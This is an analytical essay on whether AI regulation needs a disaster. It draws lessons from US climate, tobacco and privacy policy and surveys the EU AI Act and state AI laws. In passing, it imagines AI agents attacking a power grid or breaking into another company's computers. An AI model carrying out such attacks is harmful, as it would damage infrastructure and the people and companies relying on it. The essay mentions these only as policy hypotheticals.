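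In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and another tie-breaking vote, to undo much of the act. They set the tax credits for electric cars to end that September, cut short those for wind and solar power, and postponed the methane charge until 2034.

Binding federal limits on greenhouse gases started with a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the 1970 Clean Air Act covered these gases. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that they endanger public health, and then set limits for cars and later for power plants. No disaster prompted these rules, but they proved easy to reverse. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2009 finding and with it the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Environmental and health groups sued to overturn the repeal.

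### Why storms and fires did not change the law

Hurricanes and wildfires look like natural focusing events, and they do change laws. After Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people in 2005, Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency but did not limit emissions. Hurricanes struck Louisiana long before anyone burned much oil, and climate change makes the worst storms more likely without being the sole cause of any one of them, so the harm from emissions is still statistical even when the disaster is obvious. Cutting emissions also would not have protected New Orleans from the next storm, whereas better levees might have.

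People also interpret a disaster according to what they already believe. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied Californian environmental ballot measures in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*. Support rose by five to six percentage points within five kilometres of a recent wildfire, but almost all of the increase came from Democratic neighbourhoods.

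One disaster may even have harmed the climate bill. In April 2010, while senators were still negotiating, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and led to the largest marine oil spill in American history. The bill's sponsors had offered more offshore drilling to win votes from Republicans and oil-state Democrats, and the spill made that offer very hard to defend. An AI disaster could also fail to produce AI regulation. If AI agents attacked a power grid, for instance, Congress might well pass a law about power grids rather than AI.

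### What AI commentators take from tobacco

Wilson uses the term "cognitive pollution" for the slow damage that social media and AI may do to people's minds. He expects a struggle like the one over tobacco, lasting decades and ending in "a settlement rather than a solution". But he insists that nobody has to wait for a disaster before acting, because governments dealt with the hole in the ozone layer before it killed people.

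The ozone case is a counterexample to the claim that strict regulation requires a disaster. Governments signed a treaty in 1987, only two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But few companies made the chemicals responsible, and they could expect to sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable safer product ready to sell. Several of Wilson's other examples support the view he disputes, since strict rules on drugs, London's air and the Rhine all followed disasters. Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children in countries that had approved it, and Congress tightened American drug law in 1962 even though an FDA reviewer had kept the drug off the American market. A country may therefore act in response to a disaster that happened mostly elsewhere.

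Others focus on the tobacco companies' methods. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, and warns that some calls for more evidence before regulating AI come from people with undisclosed industry ties. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways an industry can bend its regulators to its own interests, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They counted 249 instances. The most common justification they recorded, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

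The study's list of mechanisms is more useful than its count of how often they appeared. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 before discussing their differences. The choice of articles also affected the count, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The definition of capture is also broad enough to include companies that ignore existing law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes what governments do. So the study shows that AI companies use many of the tobacco industry's methods, but not that those methods explain the lack of federal AI rules.

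Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like the makers of cigarettes and opioids, who knew of dangers and did not talk about them. By September 2026 he was accusing his own industry of something similar. "For too long the industry lied", he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and he called for AI development to slow down.

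Critics of Anthropic's CEO suspect a commercial motive for his support of regulation. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objects that the rules he wants are ones that Anthropic can afford. Rivals of Philip Morris raised a similar objection to the 2009 tobacco bill, which they nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they thought it would protect the market leader. Perhaps it did, but it also gave the FDA powers that health campaigners had sought for years. A company's self-interest is a reason to read its proposals closely rather than reject them unread.

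### Companies that advertise the danger

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the comparison with tobacco misses what is new about the AI industry's strategy. Cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to findings that linked smoking to cancer by asking for more research. AI executives instead announce that their products might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril thinks this draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built.

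His evidence is mostly timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Yet the European Union's AI Act, adopted the next year, covers present harms as well as the most powerful models, so if the warnings were meant as a distraction, they only partly worked.

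Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that the warnings are a ploy. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, though companies may also benefit from them. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret plan.

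The same industry can exaggerate future dangers and deny present ones. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and YouTube were accused in court of building addictive products, their experts argued in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. For catastrophic risks, however, his contrast implies that AI companies don't face one of the pressures that tobacco companies did. Leaked documents damaged the tobacco industry because they showed that executives privately believed what they publicly denied. AI executives describe the danger on television, so a leak showing that they believe in it would not have the same effect.

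### Whether AI policy will gather dust

Economists have recommended a price on carbon for decades, but Congress has never adopted one. A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, considers whether recommended AI policies will also go unadopted. It applies to AI the climate economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong precautions. The case is more urgent for AI because some experts expect its worst dangers within years, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away.

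A carbon price may be too pessimistic a precedent for some AI rules. It raises the cost of petrol and heating for nearly every voter, much as McCain's bill would have raised the price of cigarettes. A rule that made a few large companies test their models would impose no visible cost on most households. People have also organised locally against data centres, as they did against smoking. The essay in Resources cites an estimate that local resistance has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment in data centres. But smoking bans dealt directly with the harm that worried people, while blocking a data centre does little to make an AI model safer.

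### The case against raising salience

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that public attention often makes policy worse, whereas campaigners who compare AI with tobacco usually want more of it. AI affects society through complicated systems, so voters will struggle to tell what it has done. Once job losses from AI become a campaign issue, voters will blame AI for unemployment of every kind, and a bill's fate will depend more on the economy than on the bill's contents. Politicians will also fit AI into their existing political fights. Bernie Sanders, who has long campaigned against corporate power, now wants a pause in AI development, and Leicht considers the bill he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez badly designed.

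He accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, could never pass without a public fight. Public anger is also good at blocking things, because a coalition can agree on what it dislikes without agreeing on anything else. But he would keep safety rules for the most advanced models out of campaigns, because they need precision. Badly written rules could do harm, for instance by leading companies to keep their best systems for internal use. He admits he is troubled by the objection that this delays the public's say, but he thinks elected representatives should have a chance to work out a solution, which voters can then judge.

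The climate record gives him some support. Senators Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin negotiated the 2022 act largely in private, after public talks had collapsed. The Deepwater Horizon spill drew enormous attention but led to no climate law. Wilson also points out that American senators spent years on violence in video games while the industry built gambling-like purchases into games for children. But the 2022 act also shows the weakness of a quiet bargain, because three years later Congress could dismantle much of it without facing a large public revolt.

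Leicht considers the objection that companies will spend heavily to prevent regulation, so their opponents have to rouse the public. He calls this a rational reaction and warns the companies that if they refuse to compromise now, they will face angrier and less careful opponents later. He also rejects the comparison to "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco, because advocates of AI regulation have money, policy staff and allies in Washington.

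He is right about the advocates' resources, but his plan depends on companies making concessions before they are under pressure. Cigarette makers began serious settlement talks only in 1997, when dozens of states were suing them and newspapers were publishing the companies' own documents. Some AI investors also seem to prefer fighting to conceding. Birhane and colleagues note that a political action committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

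## Privacy: public support, repeated scandals and no federal law

The United States has no general federal law on how companies may collect, use and sell personal data. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of data, including credit files (1970), video rentals (1988), medical records (1996) and data that websites collect from children under 13 (1998). The medical-records law covers hospitals and insurers but not most fitness apps, even when an app holds the same information. Where none of these laws applies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company's greatest legal risk often comes from breaking a promise in its own privacy policy.

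More than 20 states have filled part of the gap by passing general privacy laws since 2018, according to *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, a July 2026 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Most of these laws let residents see their data, delete it and refuse its sale, and nearly all leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

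In *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), Colleen McClain and colleagues at Pew found that 72% of adults favoured more regulation of what companies do with personal data and 7% favoured less. Majorities of both Republicans (68%) and Democrats (78%) favoured more. But privacy seems to have the same low salience as AI. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) quotes David Saunders, a privacy lawyer who doubts that Congress will ever put privacy ahead of the economy, immigration and national security.

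### Which scandals produced laws

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax announced that hackers had taken the records of about 147 million Americans, including Social Security numbers. Equifax had failed to install a security update that had been available for about two months. Congress held angry hearings, but within seven weeks of the announcement the Senate voted to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for customers to bring class actions against financial companies. The one clear gain for consumers came in May 2018, when a law that mostly loosened banking rules also required credit bureaus to let people freeze their files for free.

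Two months earlier, newspapers had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the personality quiz that collected it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress for two days. The FTC later fined the company $5 billion, which it could do because Facebook had broken a 2012 settlement with the agency. As after Three Mile Island, the regulator used its existing powers and Congress gave it no new ones.

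Congress has responded to some smaller scandals with laws covering particular kinds of records. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of 146 videos that the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The films were harmless, but within about a year Congress had made it illegal for video shops to disclose what their customers watched. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor-vehicle records, and Congress restricted access to such records in 1994.

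The number of victims doesn't explain the difference. Legislators could picture themselves in Bork's position, and the remedy was obvious and affected one small industry. Something similar happened in California in 2002, when hackers broke into a payroll database covering 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The state soon passed the country's first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches.

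The harm from the Equifax breach was much harder to see. American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military, and the stolen records never turned up for sale, so few victims could point to a loss. Breaches are also routine. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"* (2023) reported nearly 1,800 in the United States in one year. An adequate law would have had to cover almost every company that keeps customer records, which meant settling disputes that the video law could avoid.

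These cases count against the sufficiency claim, with the caveat that neither big scandal killed anyone. They suggest that an event leads to a law when a cheap, specific fix is available, and that the law will probably go no further than that fix.

### The bill that passed its committee 53 to 2

Congress came closest to a general privacy law in 2022. *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (Kerry, 2024) describes how the senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee negotiated that spring. Three of the four agreed on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed and given people rights over the data companies held. A House subcommittee approved the bill two days after its introduction in June, and the full committee approved a revised version 53 to 2 in July.

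Both votes against came from California Democrats, who objected to the bill's preemption of state law. A federal privacy law can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress let people opt out of the sale of their data, for example, a state law that required companies to ask permission first would survive under a floor but probably not under a ceiling. Businesses want a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules. States with strict laws object that a ceiling would weaken their protections and keep them from regulating whatever companies invent next.

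The 2022 bill would have barred states from setting stricter privacy rules, with many exceptions that kept parts of state law. It would also have authorised California's privacy agency to enforce the federal rules, but the agency said state law would not let it do so. Governor Gavin Newsom and other state officials also objected, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, never brought the bill to a vote.

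The other dispute is over who can sue. Some Democrats want people to be able to sue companies themselves, because regulators have small staffs and may lose interest after an election. Businesses fear class actions in which a small sum per person adds up to a huge total. They point to Illinois, where a law on facial scans and fingerprints allows private suits and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one. The 2022 bill allowed lawsuits only after a two-year delay, and the person had to notify the authorities first. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was the negotiator who had not endorsed the bill, and she considered its enforcement too weak. It might therefore have died in the Senate even if Pelosi had allowed a vote.

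### The attempts of 2024 and 2026

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. It combined the stronger right to sue that Democrats wanted most with the broader preemption that Republicans wanted most, though each party disliked the other's demand. A June redraft dropped the civil-rights provisions, and the groups that cared about them withdrew their support. House Republican leaders also disliked the bill, partly because of the lawsuits it would allow, and the committee cancelled its vote at the last minute. IAPP's *US Senate committee's AI hearing reaffirms proposed APRA divide* describes the House as in a stalemate by the time Cantwell held a hearing on privacy and AI that July.

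House Republicans wrote the next bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats and introduced it in April 2026. It would give people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data and to refuse targeted advertising, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). It would also override state privacy laws, and individuals could not sue under it. At a hearing in June, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said, "We're competing with China to innovate", as reported in Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Consumer advocates at the hearing thought the bill too lenient on companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies, Advocates Wrestle Over National Data Privacy Standard* (2026). Hawaii's consumer-protection office objected that a federal ceiling on privacy protections would stop the state's legislature from responding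 to new technology, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

The bill has not left committee, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of any general privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that a subcommittee of Guthrie's committee advanced a much narrower bill that month on parental consent and children's social media.

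### Low salience or deadlock

Low salience alone can't explain this record, because Congress has passed other privacy laws that hardly any voters demanded. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and voted unanimously to stop data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Both measures became law the next month. The votes exasperated Kerry because a general privacy law would have addressed much of the same problem. But neither measure required California to give anything up or exposed American companies in general to class actions.

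The disputes over preemption and lawsuits are therefore the better explanation of which bills fail. Privacy's low salience explains why politicians don't lose votes when a bill fails. Voters didn't punish Pelosi for shelving a bill that almost every committee member had supported, or the Republicans who stopped its successor. If privacy decided elections, both parties would have had a reason to accept a compromise they disliked. The 2009 climate bill failed in a similar way, when a few senators with strong local interests outweighed a majority that cared only a little.

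Delay also makes the deadlock worse, because each new state law gives companies another reason to want one national standard and gives another state's delegation a law to defend. Kerry predicted in 2019 that California's law could become such an obstacle. There were 14 state laws by March 2024, and there are now more than 20.

### Europe and California acted without a catastrophe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. It requires a legal ground, such as consent, for any use of personal data. It also gives people rights over their data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, and no disaster prompted the proposal.

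A scandal did help the EU pass its General Data Protection Regulation. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency collected from American internet companies. *The MNC-Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) argues that the resulting public attention weakened the American companies that had been lobbying against the regulation. The European Parliament backed it by 621 votes to 10 the following March. Snowden's disclosures were a kind of focusing event, but they came when a complete draft already existed, whereas Congress had none when the Equifax and Cambridge Analytica scandals broke.

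California's 2018 privacy law owes much to an unusual procedure, the ballot initiative, which puts a proposed law directly to voters if enough of them sign a petition. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million of his own money on an initiative, and his campaign gathered over 600,000 signatures. Companies had good reason to fear the vote, because polls favoured the measure and California's legislature can't easily amend a law that voters have passed. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if legislators passed an acceptable law by the end of June. They did so unanimously on the last possible day and, as a concession to companies, gave consumers a much narrower right to sue than the initiative would have.

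The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke while the campaign was collecting signatures and certainly helped, though Mactaggart had started the year before. The initiative mattered more because it made doing nothing risky for the industry. Voters didn't need to rank privacy above the economy, since the ballot would have asked them about privacy separately. Congress never faces that pressure because the United States has no national initiative process. About half the states have one, and campaigners for AI rules could use it.

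### Privacy law as a groundwork for AI rules

By 2023, the deadlock over privacy was already affecting efforts to regulate AI. Matt Laslo's article for Wired that year, *The Senate's AI Future Is Haunted by the Ghost of Privacy Past*, described senators who wanted to regulate AI but kept running into privacy questions they had never settled. Many of them thought a privacy law was part of the answer. Kerry counted 17 House members and three senators, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had recommended one as a way to address AI and related problems.

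ITIF makes this case for the SECURE Data Act, calling data privacy "the missing foundation" for AI policy. The bill would let people opt out of automated profiling in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and health care. It also copies language that most state privacy laws use, which ITIF hopes will make compromise easier. Neither party can pass a privacy law alone, so waiting for a friendlier Congress is pointless.

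That last point is convincing, but a privacy law would be a foundation for only some AI rules. It could limit which personal records a company feeds into a model or how a bank uses the result. It would do very little about an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. If Congress insisted on settling privacy first, the safety rules would also have to wait until the argument about class actions ended.

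### The AI laws that already exist

Governments have so far adopted binding rules for AI faster than they did for privacy, and every law in this table passed before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

| Law | Passed | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Bans some uses, such as social scoring; sets safety and oversight requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring; makes developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
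| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protects whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident and a state office to oversee them; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | 2026 | Similar duties, plus audits by outside firms |

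The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, partly relying on software, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. But the Commission had already set out its plans in 2020, before the resignation. Legislators added most of the duties on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a popular product led to some of the regulation that people expect to follow a disaster.

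In Washington, too, an AI capability has persuaded people to act before any accident did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a federal AI bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that she was persuaded by Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills.

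### Preemption comes to AI

State AI laws have survived several attempts to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A group of lawmakers led by Matsui (2025) later cited the vote as a clear bipartisan message. The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he knew he had lost.

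Ordinary voters probably had little to do with the moratorium's defeat. About 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose it. State officials are an organised group with a direct interest in keeping their powers, and they beat a well-funded industry on an issue that got little public attention. The same kind of loyalty to state law helped defeat a federal privacy bill.

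Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill that November. More than 280 state legislators and 36 attorneys general objected, and the attempt also failed, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "the most onerous and excessive laws" of the states (Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025)). The order directs the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by himself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework with preemption by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. State legislators of both parties kept passing AI laws, according to Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (June 2026).

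Obernolte and Trahan's draft, also from June, would give a federal agency power to license AI auditors and set minimum standards for the safety plans companies publish. In return, it would block for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet but thinks Congress should reject it as written. He would accept losing the California, New York and Illinois laws in exchange for stronger federal versions, but he expects courts to read "specifically regulating the development" as covering more than those laws. His objection is easier to meet than California's was in 2022, because a clearer definition might be enough.

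Congress has not made that trade. PYMNTS's *Lame Duck Congress Faces Deadline on Cybersecurity and AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the AI bills were still unfinished when members returned after the November elections, so the state laws stand. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that in September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. It dealt with data centres, the part of AI that voters have noticed.

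### Whether disclosure is enough

A defender of the necessity claim can answer that the American laws hardly regulate anything. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risks, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives no official the power to stop a release. Most Americans want independent safety standards, which go well beyond a published plan.

Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI meets California's requirements with a short document written in cursory, general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The law may even encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, and a plan that promises little is hard to break. Privacy policies have had this weakness for decades. The Illinois audits go further, but the AI company chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors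 to compete by causing as little trouble as possible.

He nevertheless thinks California was right to start with light regulation. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it and later signed the weaker SB 53.

SB 53 is still binding regulation, and it passed without a disaster. The claim that regulation requires a disaster therefore holds only in a narrower form, that American governments won't impose strict safety requirements on AI developers until something terrible happens. No state law refutes that yet. The European Union has imposed such requirements without a catastrophe, but it had also passed a general privacy law while Congress was still debating who could sue over privacy violations.
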